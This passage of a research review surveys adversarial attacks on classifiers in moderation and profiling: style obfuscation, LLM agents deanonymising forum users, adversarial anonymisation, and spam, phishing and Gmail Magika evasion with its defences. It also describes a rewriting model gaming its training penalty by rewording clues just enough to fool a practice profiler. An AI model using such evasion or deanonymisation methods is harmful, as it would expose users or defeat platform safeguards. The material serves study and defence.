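Ratings are easier to alter than posts because a changed number does not have to read naturally. But a person who rates an app they have never used misleads anyone who relies on that rating.

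### Disguising writing style and faces

Work on hiding an author's traits grew out of stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Reddy and Knight substituted words in Twitter and Yelp posts to change the gender that a classifier predicted. *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021) addressed the more realistic case in which the user has no access to the profiler's model or data. Its substitutions transferred well to the profiler's model and pushed accuracy below chance. For gender, however, a well-informed profiler could reverse the predictions and do better than chance.

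In *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017), Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues trained software to alter photographs of faces so that a gender classifier gets them wrong, but they still look realistic and a face matcher still recognises the person. Later systems tried to defeat any gender classifier (*FlowSAN*, 2019) or to protect several traits at once (*PrivacyNet*, 2020).

This approach suits an organisation that needs to verify people's identities but has no reason to know their gender. It is less useful to someone posting a selfie, because a profiler who can match the face to a named account elsewhere may find the person's gender there.

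### Traits that survive removal

Elazar and Goldberg studied whether a model can discard all information about an author's race, gender or age. They trained a model on an unrelated task, such as predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The model first converts each tweet into a list of numbers, called a representation. At the same time, they trained a second classifier to predict the trait from the representation, and trained the model to make that classifier fail. By the end of training, the second classifier was right about half the time, no better than chance.

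The researchers then stopped changing the model and trained a new classifier on its finished representations, using the same design as the one that had failed. It identified gender correctly 58.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% without any attempt at removal, and age 57.3% of the time, compared with 59.4%, so the procedure removed very little. For race, accuracy was 56% or 63%, depending on the model's main task. Using stronger or more numerous opposing classifiers during training sometimes helped, but no version removed a trait completely.

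The model was trained to defeat one classifier, and that classifier's failure gave a false impression of safety. A user who tests a post against a single surrogate classifier may be misled in the same way, because a profiler can train any number of new classifiers on the post once it is public. The experiment's percentages do not carry over to this case, because it changed a model's representations, not the tweets.

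The 58.5% accuracy is for a single tweet. If a profiler took the majority verdict across 101 tweets and the errors were independent, it would be right about 96% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a woman whose style resembles that of the men in the training data will be misclassified repeatedly, but access to a long posting history still makes a weak signal much more useful to a profiler.

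### Does one altered post help when hundreds remain?

Against a profiler who takes a majority verdict, one altered post hardly matters. If the profiler is right about a share *p* of unaltered posts and a share *q* of altered ones, the user can expect to change the overall verdict only by altering more than this share of the history:

**Share to alter = (p − 0.5) ÷ (p − q)**

In the Adv4SG test of gender on Twitter, the classifier's accuracy was about 62% on original posts and about 18% on altered ones. At those rates, a user with 500 posts would have to alter 140 of them (28%) to bring average accuracy down to about 50%. If the changes lowered accuracy by only half as much against the profiler's actual model, the user would have to alter 280 posts (56%).

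Altering only new posts may therefore take years to have an effect, and old ones are often easy to find. Reddit's data service lists only the 1,000 most recent threads in a community, but Wyss and Overdorf found the identifiers of older threads in the Internet Archive and used them to retrieve those threads from Reddit. This gave them up to about 22 times as many threads as Reddit's list alone.

A post that states the trait outright is an exception. Deleting "I turned 40 on Tuesday" before anyone copies it would do more to hide the user's age than rewording dozens of other posts.

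### What can language models infer?

A conventional profiler needs labelled examples of every trait it predicts, but a language model can guess a trait from a prompt without them. The test instructions in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) present the task as a guessing game in which the model reads one author's Reddit comments, reasons through the clues and gives its three best guesses.

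Some models can profile a user without being given any posts. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) gave web-browsing models only an X account name and asked for the owner's age, gender, social class and politics. The models' accuracy was moderate to high.

The most worrying results are about working out who a user is. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, based on their posts. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them (67%), but named the wrong person for 25. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

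All 338 had openly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. People who are trying to stay anonymous probably reveal less, so a smaller share of them would be identified. The effort required matters as much as the success rate. A skilled investigator could already do this work, but it might take hours per person, and that protected most people because nobody would spend that long on them.

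In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues measured how much a longer posting history helps in matching accounts that belong to the same person. They took Reddit users who discussed films in both a general forum and more specialised ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. They set the system so that 90% of its matches were correct. It matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

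Replacing words with synonyms would not prevent such matches, because the clue is the choice of films. Keeping different interests on different accounts might help, but users would lose some of the conversations that made the accounts worth having. Platforms could limit bulk collection of posts, and AI companies could block requests to identify people. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking, since each step of their method looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

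### Rewriting posts with a language model

The same ability can help the user. Older privacy filters delete explicit identifiers such as names and addresses, but *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) points out that they often miss clues that depend on context. For example, a complaint about a particular tram line can reveal a city without naming it. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), browser extensions can also highlight personal details in a chatbot message before the user sends it, and let the user decide what to remove.

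In a more thorough method, called adversarial anonymisation, a language model guesses the author's traits and explains its reasoning. A rewriting model then removes the clues behind those guesses. The two repeat this until the first model stops making guesses or they reach a fixed number of rounds. Until recently this required a large model on a company's servers, a dependence that *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) also notes. The user therefore had to send the private text to a third party to protect it.

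In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a model small enough to run on the user's device. It removed substantially more private information than rewriting methods based on larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it balanced privacy and readability as well as those methods or better.

When training penalised a model that rewrites text to hide a trait only for the practice profiler's correct guesses, the model kept the revealing clue and reworded it just enough to cause a wrong guess. A stronger profiler then recovered the trait. When the training penalised any confident guess, right or wrong, the model had to delete the clue.

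That is a reason to doubt that Adv4SG still protects people. It looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, as the failed version learned to do. Li and colleagues tested it on small neural networks, but a large language model can usually read a misspelled word and may draw the same conclusion from a synonym.

Deleting a clue sometimes removes information the message needs. Someone who asks which schools in Leeds have places has to mention Leeds. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh required each rewrite to keep a minimum level of readability and meaning, and to be between half and twice the original length. Without the length limit, the model learned to protect privacy by producing almost no text.

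The evidence for GRASP also comes from comments by invented people, which a language model scored for privacy and readability. The tests used individual texts, so they do not measure what a profiler could learn by combining several hundred rewritten posts from one account.

Rewriting also protects only text. Movement can reveal personal traits too, and users can hardly change the way they move. Jarin and colleagues recorded people's body, eye, hand and facial movements in ten virtual-reality apps, and could infer some personal traits from the recordings with F1 scores of up to about 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

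### Do the same tools help people break platform rules?

A tool that changes a classifier's output while preserving a text's meaning can work on scams as well as restaurant reviews. Adversarial anonymisation closely resembles the repeated rewriting that Jian and colleagues used against moderation models.

Unlike someone protecting their privacy, a seller evading a filter has to keep the offer and a way to make contact, so a tool that deletes revealing details would be of little use if those were the details the filter detected. Tools that disguise words are more useful to sellers, but they protect privacy least reliably.

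Hiding a writing style conflicts more directly with moderation. Wyss and Overdorf note that platforms can use style to find accounts run by the same person, including accounts that spread disinformation or try to influence Wikipedia articles. A rewriting tool that protects a whistleblower from an employer could also help a banned harasser return unnoticed. The platform would then have to rely on other evidence, such as several accounts using the same phone.

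A teenager could in principle use a tool like Adv4SG to make their writing look adult, but rewriting does not change the other signals that account-based age models use. A tool that only deletes clues would not make a child look like an adult, since it leaves the model with less evidence in both directions. An adult who hides their age in their writing may therefore leave a platform unsure, and have to prove their age with a face scan or an identity document.

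## How do these attacks compare with evasion of other machine-learning systems?

Much of the early research on evading classifiers concerned email spam. The first filters classified messages by their words, so spammers added harmless words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. When operators adjusted the filters, spammers found new ways to evade them.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this contest as a game in which both sides have costs. Their filter adds up the evidence from each word and flags a message if the total is over a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if:

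**Cost of the changes < value of getting the message through**

Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold. Removing the product's name would lower the score by 4 points but cost the spammer $5 in lost sales. Misspelling "free" would lower it by 2 points and cost $1, and adding a friendly sentence would lower it by 1.5 points and cost 50 cents. The cheapest way to get under the threshold is to misspell the word and add the sentence, for $1.50. If getting the message through is worth less than that, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

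An operator who can predict these changes can build a filter that accounts for them. In spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, such a filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But they assumed that the spammer knew everything about the original filter and that the spammer did not expect the operator to anticipate the attack.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and learns by submitting others. For a common type of filter, they proved that an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible can find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can do this without working out the whole filter, and the number of queries needed grows at a manageable rate with the size of the vocabulary. Lowd and Meek still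 assumed that the attacker knew which features the filter used, and that flagged queries did the attacker no more harm than any others.

Research on neural networks mostly developed separately from this work. It grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. In the usual test, the attacker is given a random picture and looks for the change that most increases the model's error without exceeding a size limit. Researchers usually search with the model's gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the error. As in the 2004 spam game, the attacker often knows the model completely, but faces a limit on the size of the change instead of a cost in lost sales.

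### What is the attacker allowed to submit?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that this size limit rarely matches a real security problem. They divided attacks into five classes by what the attacker may submit. The examples in the last column come partly from their paper and partly from cases in earlier sections.

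| Class | What the attacker may submit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given item, changed so slightly that nobody can tell it from the original | Someone distributing harmless pictures altered to trigger a filter |
| Content-preserving change | A given item, changed visibly as long as its content survives | A harasser posting a particular photograph of the victim; a user editing a post to mislead a profiler |
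| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to an observer | A minor with a drawn-on beard |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the payload | A spammer; a harasser writing a threat |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Someone feeding an adult's face to an age check that does not look for fakes |

The class depends on what the attacker is trying to do as well as who the attacker is. A harasser can write a threat in any words that will frighten the victim, but has to preserve a particular photograph if the aim is to humiliate someone with it. Similarly, a minor trying to pass an age check has to look genuine only if a person or a liveness check is screening for fakes.

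Few of these attackers are limited to tiny changes, because their audience has no original to compare with and often wants the content. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an illegal stream of a boxing match, whose viewers will put up with cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can even design a picture from scratch to get past the filter.

The usual limits on the size of a change are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left changes many pixel values, so it counts as a large change even though hardly anyone would see it.

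An attacker may also have a much easier option than making tiny changes to an input. Researchers often justify work on such changes with the example of someone who alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this person could knock the sign over instead. Similarly, most of the hateful messages in the Twitch audit got past the chat filter unaltered.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody could detect. The attack that makes guard models reject harmless photographs comes close. Its victims are not cooperating with the attacker, so a shop, for example, will not use a product photograph with strange patches of colour. The photograph only has to look normal, since the shop may never see the original, but keeping the changes tiny is the simplest way to achieve this.

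### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for evidence that anyone outside research uses these methods. A database with more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since a company may not notice an attack or choose not to report it.

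The researchers then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that imitated the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. Most of the rest looked unlike anything in the detector's training data.

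The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, often several on the same page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. None of these methods requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used some of them for decades.

This sample could have missed the most successful attacks because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about. It would catch attackers who stopped just past the threshold, but not those who calculated a change that made the detector confident a page was safe. The researchers also could not tell for certain how the attackers had made their pages. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

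Yuan and colleagues searched Chinese pornography advertisements and found no adversarial examples. Their search is better evidence on this point because every picture in it had fooled at least one detector.

### Why simple tricks are often enough

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the attackers' preference to the resources each attack requires. They analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

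The winners used the fewest queries, but they were a team of two and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The person who came third worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent some of their time waiting to see how others did, so the number of days is not a precise measure of work. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated most of its attempts. If a criminal faced no penalty for failed queries, that team's method might take the least effort of the four.

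Facebook's defence against spam shows why fooling a classifier may also not be enough. One of the paper's authors worked at Meta, and it describes four layers:

1. **Automation:** Is a program performing the action?
2. **Access:** Did the person get the account or permission legitimately?
3. **Activity:** Does the account behave like an ordinary user's?
4. **Application:** Does the content itself break a rule?

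Most attacks in research papers target only the fourth layer. A spammer has to get past all four and usually cannot tell which one blocked a post. Repeated automated queries may be stopped at the first layer, before enough of them reach a content classifier to be useful to the attacker. The account bans during the Twitch audit are consistent with this, though the paper does not report how much spam each layer stops.

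Researchers seldom test real machine-learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks on machine learning or defences against them at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on a real system, and 27% did not mention costs.

### How much access do outsiders have?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, as a white-box evasion attack requires. Another 34.6% said outsiders could submit inputs but not obtain the model.

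About 37% of respondents said outsiders could make no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the 11 black-box attacks in an earlier review needed that many queries. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often study conditions that are rare in practice.

That comparison understates the research's relevance, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries when the higher categories are included. The survey also measured access, not whether an attack would succeed.

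The respondents worked in many industries, including healthcare and car manufacturing, where a model may never receive input from the public. Social platforms have to accept posts from strangers, so their classifiers are among the more exposed to attack. The main protection for these classifiers is that attackers face consequences if they are caught.

### Has later evidence changed the picture?

Two later papers on intrusion detection, which monitors network traffic for break-ins, support Apruzzese and colleagues. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially hard when the model keeps changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients, and that the features of network traffic depend on one another,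 so an attacker can't change them freely. However, both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real attackers don't use gradients, so they are not independent evidence for it.

The strongest counterexample is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a study of Gmail by Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025). They agree that calculated attacks are rarely the easiest way to cause harm, but they found one that was practical.

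Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. It first looks for known threats, then identifies the type of file and sends it to a scanner for that type. One of the tools it uses to identify files is a neural network called Magika. At the time, Gmail used exactly the version of Magika that Google had published, so anyone could download the model and practise attacking it. An attacker who made Magika mistake a PDF for something else could get the file sent to the wrong scanner, without having to fool the PDF scanner.

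The researchers changed only bytes that did not affect what a file did. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. With Google's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another account of their own, and it arrived.

The 90% success rate applies to Magika, and the researchers report no rate for Gmail as a whole. For the full demonstration, they chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed. They also had to get past Gmail's other checks on file types, and the way they did so might have made some recipients less likely to open the file. Still, the attack required neither secret information nor the laborious work of hiding what the malware did.

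No criminal is known to have used this attack, so it does not refute the claim about real attackers, but it does weaken the idea that using gradients takes too much effort for them. Language models also weaken the argument about effort, because they automate some of the work that took the contest's teams days. The rewriting attack by Jian and colleagues needed neither gradients nor a person to think of each new disguise.

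### Can Gmail's repair work elsewhere?

Google could have left the published model unchanged and used a retrained one in Gmail. In a test of this defense, an attack developed on one surrogate model succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, but an attacker who trained more surrogates could regain much of the original success rate. Training the model on attacked files helped only against changes no larger than those it was trained on, and training it to resist 15 changed bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

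The proposed defense scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model examines them. The model learns from the scrambled bytes, but an attacker without the key can't train a close copy of it. Even with 512 surrogate models, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has added the defense to Gmail.

The drop from 90% to 20% overstates the benefit of scrambling. Some of it comes from keeping the new model private, since only the original attacker had the exact model. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker with the key, or with enough direct attempts on the system, could do better. Malware authors have no particular reason to stop at 50 bytes, since nobody looks at the bytes.

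A social platform that uses an unmodified downloadable guard model has the same weakness Gmail had. Retraining the model privately would help a little, but scrambling may not suit text or photographs. Nasr and colleagues suspect that scrambling worked because file types have very different patterns, and warn that it might make a model much less accurate on subtler tasks.

### Moderation, malware and intrusion detection

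The table compares the three settings. Individual systems vary, especially in how much feedback an outsider gets.

| | Moderation | Malware detection | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what must still accept the altered input? | Readers or viewers | The victim's computer | The network and the target machine |
| What feedback does the attacker get? | Whether a post stays up, and sometimes the reason for its removal | Whether a test file gets through | Often none, since alarms go to the defender's staff |
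| What does a failure cost? | A post, and eventually an account | The file, if the defender adds it to a list of known threats | Possibly the attacker's access, and it warns the defender |
| How do the correct labels change? | Rules and slang change, so the same words can become acceptable or harmful | A given file's behaviour is fairly stable, but new kinds appear | Normal traffic changes with the network |

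Malware authors can alter far more of their input than spammers can. They can encrypt most of a program and let it unpack itself on the victim's computer, whereas spammers have to keep their advertisements readable. But malware authors have to be more precise, because one wrong byte in the wrong place may stop a file from opening, while a reader can still understand a misspelled word.

Moderation is easier to attack than intrusion detection because it gives attackers more feedback. A spammer can see whether a post stays up, but someone breaking into a company's network may not know they have set off an alarm until the defender blocks them. A single failure can end the whole operation, so the intruder has much less room to experiment.

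In content moderation, the correct label for a post can change, which makes a classifier harder both to maintain and to copy. When a harmless word becomes a code for drugs, the operator's training data is out of date. Once the operator has learned the code, an attacker's surrogate model that lacks it is out of date too. Malware labels depend on whether a file does something harmful, so an attacker can build a useful surrogate without guessing how a company interprets its own rules. The task of Magika, a file-type classifier, was easier still to copy because people agree on what a PDF is.

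### Why test with gradients if attackers don't use them?

An attack can fail because the classifier is strong or because the attacker searched badly. Gradients make the search much better, and an operator can always use them on its own model to look for the worst case, even if today's spammers rely on blur and stickers.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the model's errors in place. Rounding an input, for example, can hide the effect of a small change from the gradient calculation, but a slightly larger change may still fool the model. The paper introduced ways around three types of this problem and defeated seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year.

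Gilmer and colleagues suggest a check for such mistakes. An insider, who knows the model, can do everything an outsider can, so a defence should not appear stronger against the insider. If it does, the insider's attack was probably poor.

A proper test therefore uses an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Sun and colleagues tested DualShield this way, but the age models trained to ignore drawn-on beards have not been tested against such an attacker.

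Even a strong search for evasions is of little use if it covers the wrong changes. A moderation classifier could resist every tiny change to a picture and still fail when someone adds a large sticker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the standard test applies to deployed systems. It is better to search as hard as possible among the changes that a spammer or a teenager could actually make, using gradients where they help.

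Operators also have limited money for defences, and Apruzzese and colleagues advise them to weigh the cost of each one against the likelihood and damage of the attack. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so a defence that costs $1 million a year is hard to justify. That probability is difficult to estimate. It could rise quickly if a reseller packaged the attack for people who could not develop it themselves, and operators could hardly predict that from past incidents.

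### Where do these cases fit in NIST's taxonomy?

The US standards agency NIST has tried to give the field a common vocabulary in its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), whose subjects include evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse. According to TrustThink's *NIST AI 100-2 E2025* (2025), the taxonomy also covers the type of system, the stage of its life at which an attack occurs, and what the attacker can do.

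The table assigns the main cases in moderation and profiling to those four headings.

| Case | Closest heading | What the heading misses |
|---|---|---|
| A spammer disguises an advertisement | Evasion | Whether customers can still understand it |
| A child draws on a beard | Evasion | Very little |
| An adult's face replaces a child's at an age check | Evasion | The age model may have given the right answer for the face it received |
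| Someone alters harmless pictures to trigger a filter | Evasion | The attacker wants a false alarm |
| Someone gets a false entry onto a list of prohibited pictures | Data poisoning | The list is not training data |
| A group files false reports about a rival | None, unless the reports train a model | People cause the error without altering the post |
| A user edits posts to mislead a profiler | Evasion | The user is protecting their privacy |
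| A profiler infers traits from posts | Possibly abuse | The classifier is working as intended |

In this field, "privacy breach" usually means extracting information about a model's training data, so it generally excludes profiling, which extracts information about the people whose posts the model reads. Apruzzese and colleagues leave profiling out of their subject because the attacker uses machine learning rather than attacking it.

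They also object to the usual meaning of "evasion". In most security work, the word describes the goal of getting past a detector, while machine-learning researchers use it for one method of doing so. A spammer who marks his own messages as "not spam" to mislead a filter is poisoning its data, but his only goal is to evade it.

Self-protection may fit the taxonomy badly because of the readers it was written for. National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* describes them as the people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. To someone running a profiling system, a user who hides their home town is a source of errors, just as a spammer is to someone running a filter. The four headings don't distinguish between these cases, so an operator who uses them to set priorities also has to ask whom a successful attack would harm.
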